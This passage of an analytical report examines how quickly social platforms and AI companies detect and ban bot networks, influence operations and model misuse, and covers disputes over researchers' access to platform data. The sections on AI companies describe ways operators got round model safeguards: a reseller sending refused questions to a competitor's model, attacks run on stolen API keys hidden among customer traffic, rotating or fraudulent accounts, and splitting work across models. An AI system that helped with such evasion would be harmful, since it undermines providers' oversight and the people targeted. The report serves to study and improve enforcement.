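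Elmas then looked for the checked accounts in a 1% sample of tweets. The comparison group was accounts that people first checked at least 120 days later, so they were similar in kind but not yet under suspicion.

| Time after the check | Checked accounts no longer seen | Comparison accounts no longer seen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28.8% | 30.5% |
| 60 days | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| 90 days | 16.5% | 14.2% |
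| 120 days | 14.5% | 11.2% |

The shares fall over time because an account has more chances to reappear in the sample. At first the checked accounts were slightly more likely to stay visible, since people usually check busy accounts. More of them vanished only later, which Elmas suggests may reflect slow enforcement.

In a follow-up in August 2026, Elmas looked up 5,000 of the checked accounts. X had suspended 11.0% of those that had vanished from the sample and 13.3% of those that had not. Most of the vanished accounts had gone quiet for reasons other than suspension, so the gap in the table is weak evidence of how quickly X acted.

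The result was clearer for 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. X had suspended 22.3% of them by August 2026, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Their odds of suspension were still more than twice as high after Elmas adjusted for follower numbers, bot scores and other differences. The accounts were live when people checked them, so suspicion came before suspension, but the suspension could have followed within days or after almost six years.

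Botometer checks also went to the university, not to Twitter, so they were not reports that Twitter could have ignored. They show that some accounts looked suspicious to outsiders while Twitter left them up. Those suspicions were not always right, however. Elon Musk's account drew the most checks of any account in a single day, in August 2022, during his court fight with Twitter over bots.

### Where the tests and the tracking studies clash

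In the spring of 2022, Pierri and colleagues found that Twitter suspended large numbers of accounts within days of their creation. In the purchase test that autumn, Twitter removed only 26% of known fake accounts in four weeks. Both findings can be true because the first covers only accounts that Twitter caught, which were often new. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended 14% of the accounts that were created in the first weeks of the war and had tweeted about it. The purchase test also counts accounts that survived, and it starts from accounts that were good enough to sell.

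Removal rates for X range from 22% for the Turkish bots to 82% in the latest purchase test and almost 97% on Japanese-language X. Some of this difference may reflect progress, since the lowest figure dates from early 2023 and the higher ones from 2025 or later, and X's rate in the purchase tests rose from 26% in 2022 to 50% in 2024. But the Turkish bots were also better hidden. They deleted their tweets and often waited a year before attacking, whereas the Chinese-language bots repeated the same phrases thousands of times. Part of the delay therefore comes from the difficulty of detecting bots that hide.

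The difficulty of detection does not fully explain why fake accounts survive. An outside team with a few hundred euros and no access to phone numbers or login records found tens of thousands of them by buying from sellers, as Twitter could have done with Devumi. Bay and Fredheim concluded in 2019 that differences between platforms were partly due to investment and determination, and the spread from 4% to 96% in 2025 supports their conclusion. The comparison is imperfect, because in earlier rounds the team could identify accounts on TikTok and YouTube only through their comments, and accounts that write comments may look more human than those that click "like".

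In both kinds of study, removing accounts rarely stopped the business. Turkish operators replaced their bots after each purge, and sellers on every platform could still fill orders in 2025. Removals may still make the business less profitable. X removed a higher share of accounts than any platform except VKontakte, and a standard mix of fake engagement cost the most there that year.

### How much audience a post has reached by the time it goes

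How much a delay matters depends on how soon people see the posts. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, measured this using Facebook posts that 2,551 American news publishers and commentators made between mid-December 2020 and mid-January 2021, around the attack on the US Capitol. Few if any of the posts came from bot networks, but they show how quickly readers react.

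Goldstein and colleagues used daily collections of the publishers' posts to estimate removal dates from when each post was last present. A further check in September 2021 confirmed that 10,811 posts were gone. The estimated dates do not rely on the company's own reporting, unlike the delays that platforms report to the European Union's database, but they are approximate. A post may have stayed up for almost a day after it was last seen, and the study could miss posts that Facebook removed within hours.

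Before the January 6 attack, the median removed post had been up for at least 21 hours. Facebook posts collected 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. Goldstein and colleagues used surviving posts from the same Pages to estimate how much engagement the removed posts would have gained, and calculated that removal had prevented only 21.2% of it. On January 12, Facebook began taking down older posts, and these 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of the expected engagement.

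The study cannot show who removed each post, but *Too little, too late* (2023), a summary by Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group behind the research, reports that almost none of the removals matched the pattern of publishers deleting their own posts. To give moderators more time, it recommends slowing the spread of posts and having staff review those that start to go viral. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about delay using a simulation in which exposure to illegal content rises steeply as removal slows.

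Sellers of fake engagement usually deliver while a post's real audience is still arriving. In 2022 they delivered 89% of the team's orders within 24 hours. A platform that removes the accounts four weeks later has missed nearly all of the period in which fake popularity could attract real readers. The most encouraging result of the 2025 round is therefore slower delivery. About 76.5% of the orders arrived within 72 hours, down from about 96% a year earlier. The team interprets this as a sign of better defenses. Sellers may also be spreading out their deliveries to avoid detection, but in that case detection is at least slowing them down.

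A long-lived bot may not have much influence. According to Fredheim and colleagues, platforms now put less effort into keeping commercial manipulators out and more into limiting how far their posts spread. A fake like that stays visible may therefore have little effect on which posts the platform promotes, and an outside buyer cannot see whether it does. On Japanese-language X, most reactions to popular posts by coordinated accounts came from other coordinated accounts. The exceptions were mainly posts with explicit sexual or illegal offers, where around 40% of reactions came from outside the Chinese-language accounts.

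## Disputes over researchers' access to platform data

Zhang and the consultants Zatko hired both said that platforms often first learned of manipulation from outsiders. Outsiders usually have to compare many accounts to find a bot network. Doing that at scale takes an API, an interface through which a program can request posts and account details from a company's servers. A company that closes or restricts its API may therefore get these warnings later.

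Outsiders also need data to check companies' claims about how quickly they act. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), TikTok's Alistair Law told British legislators that 95% of the rule-breaking content TikTok removed in the third quarter of 2025 came down within 24 hours. Like Meta's 99.9%, this figure leaves out rule-breaking content that the company never removed. An outsider could test it by collecting posts as they appear and checking later whether they are still up. TikTok's official route for such work is a research API with about 1,000 users worldwide, a number the committee's chair found unimpressive.

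### Twitter's public archives

Twitter was once the most open of the large platforms. On October 17, 2018, it published everything it had found from two operations, including more than 10 million tweets. The release covered 3,613 accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency and 770 that may have come from Iran, according to Twitter's *Retrospective Review* (2019). Twitter said independent analysis was a key step toward a shared understanding of such threats.

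The policy soon helped Twitter correct its own mistake. Within days of a further release on January 31, 2019, an outside researcher contacted the company, which led it to correct its claim that 228 accounts were linked to Russia. The same review described 764 accounts from Venezuela, of which 588 had lost access before November 2017, at least 15 months before Twitter disclosed them. Twitter may have suspended them as ordinary spam without realizing that they belonged together.

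The archives covered only networks that Twitter had already caught, so researchers could learn from them how long a caught operation had run but not how many others were still running. In December 2021 Twitter announced that it would replace open publication with a consortium of vetted researchers. The consortium stalled after Musk bought the company in October 2022 and most of the staff behind it left.

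### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook's dispute with New York University concerned political advertisements. The university's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why it had targeted them. Facebook's public library of advertisements left out the targeting information. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop. On August 3, 2021, it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut them off from Facebook's official research tools.

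Facebook objected to scraping, the copying of data from a site with software instead of through an approved interface. It said the extension collected information about people without their consent, and it cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers. Two days after the ban, an official at the agency wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The letter removed Facebook's strongest legal argument but did not oblige the company to restore the accounts.

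The ban came about half a year after Edelson's group finished the daily data collection for its study of Facebook removals. The study found that the removed posts had gathered most of their engagement before they came down. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that Facebook also threatened AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, in 2021. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch.

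### The end of free access to Twitter

Twitter began letting researchers use its data in 2006, opened a free program for academics in 2021, and closed that program in the spring of 2023. The European Commission's (2026) decision against X describes what replaced it.

| Access | Price per month | Posts a researcher could collect per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic program, until spring 2023 | Free | 10 million |
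| Free tier | Free | None |
| Basic tier | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro tier | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise tier | From $42,000 | Negotiated |

Musk said in February 2023 that scammers and manipulators were abusing the free interface to run bots, and that a fee with an identity check would deter them. The new tiers fit this reason poorly, because the free tier still let bots publish posts but no longer let researchers collect the posts they need to study bots. A fee for bulk publishing would have addressed Musk's concern without affecting research.

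The Commission conservatively counted more than 100 research projects that stopped between April and November 2023. Botometer, which needed fresh data on each account it scored, also stopped. Elmas found that its public checks fell from about 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July. The service returned in September 2024 but gives only past scores, so it can't assess accounts created this year.

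### X's lawsuits

X also sued groups that had published unfavorable findings. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hateful posts. X alleged that the group had scraped X's site and improperly used another organization's login to a commercial analysis tool. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, over a report that major brands' advertisements had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had manipulated its feed to produce those pairings. A judge in Texas let that case proceed in August 2024.

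Neither report was about bot networks, so the suits affect bot research mainly by making it look risky. X's terms forbade all scraping without its consent, and researchers told the Commission that university ethics boards were unlikely to approve projects that broke a platform's terms.

### CrowdTangle and its replacement

Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, 12 weeks before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used the tool to see which posts on public Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts were spreading. Meta said its new Content Library offered more complete data, and in one respect it does, since it shows how often people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms do not qualify.

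Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of how much of Instagram the new Content Library shows. They ran accounts that imitated ordinary users during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed showed them, and looked for the same posts in the library. The library's follower threshold alone excluded 49.35% of them. Posts can also take up to four days to appear in the library, so a researcher who relies on it may find a campaign only after most of its audience has seen it.

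The official tools are just as weak for timing removals. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts in the test had become inaccessible through TikTok's research API, often because they had broken the platform's rules. Researchers would need these posts to measure how fast TikTok acts. Both companies' tools also omit moderation labels that their websites send to users' devices.

The Content Library's follower threshold can hide much of a network from researchers. *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections*, published in August 2025 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a pro-Russian network on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The posts DFRLab collected ran from December 2024 to June 6, 2025. The library covers only accounts and Pages with more than 1,000 followers. It returned 55 of 121 accounts, or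 45%, and the other 66 had too few followers to appear. DFRLab elsewhere counts 116 Facebook and 17 Instagram accounts, which would lower the share to 41%. It found the accounts missing from the library with other tools that collect public posts.

When researchers can't see some of a platform's accounts, they can miss an even larger share of the coordinated groups. For example, a researcher might suspect coordination only after seeing the same text from at least three accounts. If five accounts publish it and each has a 45% chance of being visible, the researcher will notice the group only about four times in ten.

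Accounts with few followers often reach few people with their own posts, which Meta could cite in defense of the threshold, but a bot that likes, shares or comments on other people's posts needs no followers. New accounts also start with none, so the threshold hides a network when a warning would be most useful, unless its operators use stolen accounts that already have an audience, as some of these seem to have done. DFRLab thought operators could plausibly keep accounts small on purpose, but it did not show that these operators had.

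### Article 40 and the fine against X

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Since August 2023, these companies have had to share data that is already public on their services, and they judge the applications themselves. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators can also request internal data, under rules that the European Commission set out in *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The second right matters more for decision lag, because only internal records show when a company first had a signal. It has been slow to start, and the Commission met the platforms on May 19, 2026 to help launch the first requests, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The duties have also applied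 to Reddit and ChatGPT since the Commission added them to its list of the largest services in August, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

X became the first company to face a penalty on December 5, 2025, when the Commission fined it €120 million (Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*), including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. X had no application form until November 2023, ten weeks after the duty began. It said researchers could have written to a general help address, but none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew this. Researchers sent 143 applications by the end of 2023, and X approved none before January 26, 2024. By May 2024 it had admitted 12 researchers, where the old program had served thousands. Marsh and Seiling found a passage that had escaped redaction, which put that month's acceptance rate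 at 4.7%. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside their other duties.

X said the law was unclear and blamed the Commission for not issuing guidance. It said it had to be cautious because someone posing as a researcher might pass data to businesses or hostile governments, and that it refused applicants based outside the EU to protect personal data. The Commission replied that the law requires only that the research concern risks in the EU, wherever the researcher lives. It also held that a platform may not use its terms to forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. That reasoning would have weakened Facebook's case against the NYU group if the dispute had arisen under the new law.

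A German court has ruled that researchers can sue to enforce their right to platform data themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, wanted X's data to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference around Hungary's April 2026 election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by people who work for the nonprofit and a legal group that backed it, reports that X called the nonprofit an activist organization with political objectives. On February 17, 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide the data free and without quotas until June 30. The nonprofit had lost a similar case over the German election a year earlier because the judges thought it had waited too long to sue (heise online's *Data access for researchers*). By the time it won the Hungarian case, about half of the pre-election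 period it wanted to study had passed.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, under which X will speed up its screening, give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them to scrape. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan, followed by an outside audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). National regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X changed auditors after receiving a critical report under the same law. X is also trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government supports it (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). Republicans in Congress have called the decision censorship.

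The Commission's cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that both companies had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. If it confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). On November 30, 2026, it made binding Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal decisions (The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026)), but these do not settle the research data issue.

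### Privacy, scraping and unreliable bot scores

The Cambridge Analytica scandal strengthens the companies' privacy argument. The political consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, which an academic had collected through a personality quiz. The data came mostly from the quiz takers' friends, who had not consented. Since then, it is reasonable for a platform to ask researchers who they are and how they will store what they collect. X also argues that bulk copies preserve posts that users later delete.

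Neither point justifies the restrictions that followed. The quiz accessed data that people had not made public, whereas most of the research at issue uses public posts. Bekavac and Palmieri also point out that X was selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it can hardly have considered the data too sensitive for screened academics. The privacy case for Meta's threshold is stronger, because someone with 40 followers may not expect to appear in a research database. But researchers looking for bots rarely need names. The European law encourages platforms to replace names with codes, and researchers could still see from coded records that 60 small accounts had posted the same text within a minute.

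Companies have also long complained that outsiders misjudge accounts because they lack private data, as Edgett told the Senate. When Musk's lawyers used Botometer in the 2022 court case, Twitter answered that the tool had rated Musk's own account as probably a bot. Botometer scores accounts from 0 to 1 but has no official cutoff for calling one a bot, so two studies of the same accounts can report different numbers of bots.

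A simple calculation supports the companies' position. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector recognizes 90% of bots but wrongly flags 10% of humans. It will flag 45 bots and 95 humans, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people. A platform that suspended all 140 accounts would harm many real users, and a journalist who counted them all as bots would report almost three times the true number.

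But this is an argument against relying on one kind of evidence. Researchers who buy fake engagement know that the accounts are for sale, and the team that tracked Turkish trend bots recognized them by behavior that real users almost never show. Access to more data would also make outsiders' mistakes easier to correct, just as publication helped to correct Twitter's.

### Whether lost access slowed enforcement

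Losing access stopped some research projects. Researchers also told the Commission that data on fake accounts often disappears within weeks, so those who regained access later could not recover what they had missed.

The claim that the platforms then acted more slowly is an inference, which assumes that outsiders sent fewer or later tips and that the companies did not make up for this with better detection. The purchase tests are evidence against it, because X's removal rate in them roughly tripled between 2022, before it closed its free interface, and 2025. But those tests measure cheap commercial fakes, which X's software can find without help. Political networks built to pass for citizens are more likely to need an outsider's tip, and following them over time takes the kind of access that X withdrew.

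X also changed owners and dismissed most of its staff within months of closing the interface, so even a clear slowdown after 2023 would be hard to attribute to researchers' loss of data access. A fair test would compare similar political networks with known starting dates from before and after the closure.

Better access to platform data would shorten some delays more than others. Facebook already knew about the Honduran network, so outsiders with good data could have sped up its removal only by publishing their findings.

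## What AI companies' misuse reports show about timing

Most evidence about how quickly AI companies act against misuse comes from case studies that the companies write themselves, much like Facebook's takedown reports. Users' conversations with a chatbot are private, so people outside the company cannot read them, whereas researchers who lost cheap access to X can still read the posts on it.

### The reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

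OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. The second, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), dealt with political manipulation. By October, the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, according to its report *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024).

For the next year and a half, OpenAI mostly published collections of cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers seven cases. Since then, the company's reports have been shorter and more frequent. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two groups of Chinese accounts. The August report covers only the International Burke Institute. The latest, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, came out on October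 8 and covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The new format should shorten the disclosure lag, because OpenAI no longer has to hold a finished case until the others in a collection are ready. Meta moved in the opposite direction when it switched to half-yearly reports.

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed ten months later and covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, covered its release on September 10. The public may have waited more than nine months to hear about an operation Anthropic stopped in early December. Anthropic says it passed information to authorities and other companies where appropriate but does not say when, so the people who most needed a warning may have received it much earlier.

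Google has published reports on the misuse of its Gemini models since January 2025, including one in early 2026 on distillation (training one model on another's answers). They mostly describe how known hacking groups use Gemini and give dates for few operations, so the cases below come from the other two companies.

### Twelve cases and their missing dates

Eight of the cases in the table are influence operations. The other four involve surveillance, hacking or biology, and most of them have better dates.

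| Case | Start | First signal | Trigger | Ban | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Not given | Not given | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Not given | September 10, 2026 |
| French advertising firm's fake news sites (Anthropic) | June or July 2025 | September 11, 2025, or later | Anthropic's own investigations | Not given | September 10, 2026 |
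| Articles for Russian state media (Anthropic) | Before September 28, 2025 | Not given | Internal detection | Not given | September 10, 2026 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) | Fake news site registered May 10, 2026 | Not given | Internal detection | Not given | September 10, 2026 |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | Not given | Not given | Tip from OpenAI | Not given | September 10, 2026 |
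| Fake personas and profiling for a surveillance vendor (Anthropic) | Not given | Not given | Not given | June 2026 | September 10, 2026 |
| Hacking campaign run on stolen keys (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | September 10, 2026 |
| State-sponsored espionage (Anthropic) | Not given | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic's own detection | Over the next ten days | November 13, 2025 |
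| Virus research through an unauthorized reseller (Anthropic) | Not given | May 2026 | Automated safety classifier | May 2026 | September 10, 2026 |
| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Website registered February 2025 | By July 17, 2026 | Investigation of AI-generated posts | "Recently" | August 25, 2026 |
| Russian front organization in Latin America (OpenAI) | By May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | October 8, 2026 |
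| Chinese posts on technology and tariffs (OpenAI) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | June 2026 |

None of the 12 cases has both a start date and a ban date, so their response lags can't be calculated from dates alone. In three cases, the ban date is known at least to the month. In two of those, the date of the first signal is also known, and the decision lag was about ten days for the espionage campaign and under a month for the virus research.

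Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had detected the espionage campaign in mid-September and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. But Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the campaign as disrupted in November. A reader who had only the later article would overestimate Anthropic's delay by more than a month.

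The three dated bans also show how long Anthropic took to disclose each case publicly after acting on it. It disclosed the espionage about seven weeks after the ten days of bans, the surveillance vendor after 10 to 14 weeks, and the virus research after 15 to 19 weeks.

Anthropic gives the hacking campaign's duration rather than its dates. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks for a month, entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a password that lets a customer's software use a model, and the customer pays for that use. The activist mixed his requests with the real customers' traffic, which helped to hide them. If Anthropic's action ended the campaign, the company took about a month to respond. By then the activist had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets.

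A month is long compared with the time such attackers need. In another case in the same report, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One of them also used a victim's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. An AI company would have to act within hours to stop the theft itself and not just the later attacks.

### What the reporting period gives away

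Anthropic's September report covers only operations disrupted from December 2025 onward, so even the bans without dates happened in that month or later.

In the French case, LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that posted comments. It used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant that varied by site. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic believes that the firm sold this as a service and that one or more of its customers may have had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda.

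Anthropic writes that it "detected signs" of coordination on September 11, 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of each other. This could mean that Anthropic noticed the articles that day, or that it found them later and gave their publication date. If it noticed them that day, its decision lag was at least 11 weeks and perhaps almost a year. Otherwise, some or all of that time was detection lag. Either way, Anthropic banned the firm at least four months after most of the fake X accounts were created.

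The Russian state-media case has a firmer deadline, Moldova's parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state news network, used Claude to turn Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. This person also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the vote. Anthropic must have banned the account at least nine weeks after the vote. The known audience was small. The one Telegram post that Anthropic matched exactly had about 2,000 views, though other Russian outlets carried versions of the story.

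Anthropic may have been faster in Malaysia. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform that profiled voters in all 222 constituencies and managed about a thousand fake X accounts. The platform's operators registered its fake news site on May 10, 2026, and Anthropic banned them by the end of August. The site was therefore at most about 16 weeks old, though the rest of the platform may have been older.

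OpenAI mentions what the Burke Institute's website claimed "as of 17 July", which suggests that OpenAI was already investigating by then, more than five weeks before it published its report. The date does not show whether the ban came before or after 17 July.

### Who raised the alarm

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations. Anthropic says outside tips led it to two of them and its own detection or investigations led it to the other seven. That is a better record than consultants found at Twitter, where employees said the company usually acted only after outsiders had flagged something. But Anthropic also follows outside leads, and some of the seven may have begun with one.

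The tip about the Central African Republic came from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, was using Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station Wagner created and funded in 2017. The operator had Claude write scripts that praised Russia and attacked France, as well as job contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". The group's research also confirmed who was involved.

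Anthropic may have had its own warning before the tip. Claude refused the operator's most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. It also flagged the political criteria the operator was using to score employees, and the operator gave them neutral names. Anthropic does not say whether either response alerted its staff or came before the tip. If nobody reviews an account after a model refuses a request, the company has an unread warning in its records. Twitter was in a similar position in 2015, when it suspended some of the Internet Research Agency's accounts without connecting them to a campaign.

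The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about operators who had returned to its service after a ban. Anthropic then found an account producing batches of 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous opinion. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same method to promote shops.

### Whether AI companies see operations earlier

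Anthropic argues that an AI company is better placed than a social platform to catch an operation early. A platform usually sees an operation once its posts are in circulation, but operators also use AI earlier, to plan campaigns, choose targets and write material. An AI company may therefore see an operation "while the operation is still being built" and stop it before it finds an audience. If this is right, AI companies should detect operations sooner than platforms do, and their bans should prevent more of the harm.

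The nine influence operations give this argument limited support because all of them had already published material. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation has spread. Category One means it has stayed in one community on one platform. One operation was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three, and the radio operation in Category Four. Anthropic did not rate the state-media accounts, but some of their work had been broadcast.

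Anthropic says it disrupted the French network "early, before it could build an authentic audience", but the network had already published almost 9,000 articles. It had few real readers, possibly because its articles were poor. Many influence operations fail even when nobody stops them, so a small audience is weak evidence that a ban came early.

The argument also depends on operators using AI from the beginning. The radio station had been running for years, and the users of the Russian state-media accounts added Claude to newsrooms that already had editors. A company can't see an operation being built if it was built before the company's model existed.

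The surveillance vendor case is a better example of early action. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The account holder was building software to classify social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and politics, and had created more than 255 fake personas. Anthropic found the project at its pilot stage and saw no sign that anyone had used the personas against real people.

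Seeing a plan early does not always stop it. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. They described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the organization's own computers. OpenAI saw the plan before any platform could have seen the posts, but it could only deny the planners access to its own model.

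A consultant used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic saw the work and banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the system because the service had already installed it on its own machines with a local AI model.

AI companies sometimes see only an operation's internal reports. A Russian operation in Latin America ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center, and its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Much of what the center published seems to have been original work by local researchers who did not know they were working for Russians, according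 to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI put this operation in Category Five, higher than any it had disrupted before, but mostly saw reports of work that others had already done.

An AI company therefore sees different evidence than a social platform does, but not necessarily earlier. It sees an operation earliest when the operator starts from scratch and relies on the model for most of the work.

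### Operators who use several models

Many operators use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a returning Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. A man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news probably also used another model. His program asked Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, but Claude could not make the images.

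An operation is harder to recognize when it splits its work among different companies' models, because each company sees only a part that may look harmless. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the conversations. The studio mixed in paid workers who could appear on video calls, and another company's model suggested short replies for them. A third model made profile pictures. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that the customer was being charged to talk to a machine, so Anthropic could recognize the fraud only by looking across accounts.

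Using several models also makes a ban less effective. The virus research case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant proposal. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that covertly gave scientists access to Claude in countries where it is not available. The reseller's software was designed to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days under new identities. The decision lag was short, but the misuse continued after the ban, so the date of the ban is a poor measure of when the misuse ended.

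Some influence operations also return after being banned. In an update on the operation known as Stop News, OpenAI (2025) described activity consistent with what it had reported the year before, but with more short videos.

Warnings between companies matter more if operators move from one company to another. OpenAI's tips led Anthropic to the Kenyan account and Meta to the Burke Institute's. None of the companies gives dates for these tips, so it is unclear whether the bans came a day or several months after the warnings.

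### When the AI company is the victim

AI companies are sometimes the target of misuse. Anthropic calls it illicit distillation when a competitor uses thousands of fake accounts to ask a model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation is common and legitimate when a company uses its own models or has permission. Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's accusations as part of a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

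A company has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its models through distillation, and less reason to worry about fake news sites in Congo. If motive explains much of the delay, we would expect companies to act faster against distillation than against such sites.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report added more companies and larger numbers.

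| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Not given |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
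| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

Anthropic measured these campaigns much more precisely than it did the influence operations. It counted exchanges over particular days, and in February it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. But it gave no date for the first signal or for most of the bans. The table shows the periods in which Anthropic counted exchanges, and the campaigns may have lasted longer.

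MiniMax is the only case in which Anthropic claims to have been early. Anthropic says it detected the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic may have reconstructed this change later from its records, or it may have watched it happen. If it watched, it knowingly let the campaign continue, perhaps to learn more. That would be a deliberate decision lag, like the time Facebook takes to map a network before removing it.

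The other figures do not suggest that Anthropic could stop distillation quickly. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to a second pool. Public exposure did not end the practice either. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which Anthropic had publicly accused in February, were active again by the summer on a larger scale. The earlier and later counts are not fully comparable, because the later ones include questions from the companies' own customers that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed to Claude.

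The clearest difference is in what Anthropic did besides banning accounts. It built classifiers to detect distillation, tightened checks on the types of account distillers used most, and made its models summarize their reasoning, which makes stolen answers less useful for training. It also began requiring some suspicious users to prove their identity, a stronger version of the phone checks Twitter used. These measures go further than the new detection rules Anthropic describes after most influence operations, although identity checks could also catch other kinds of misuse.

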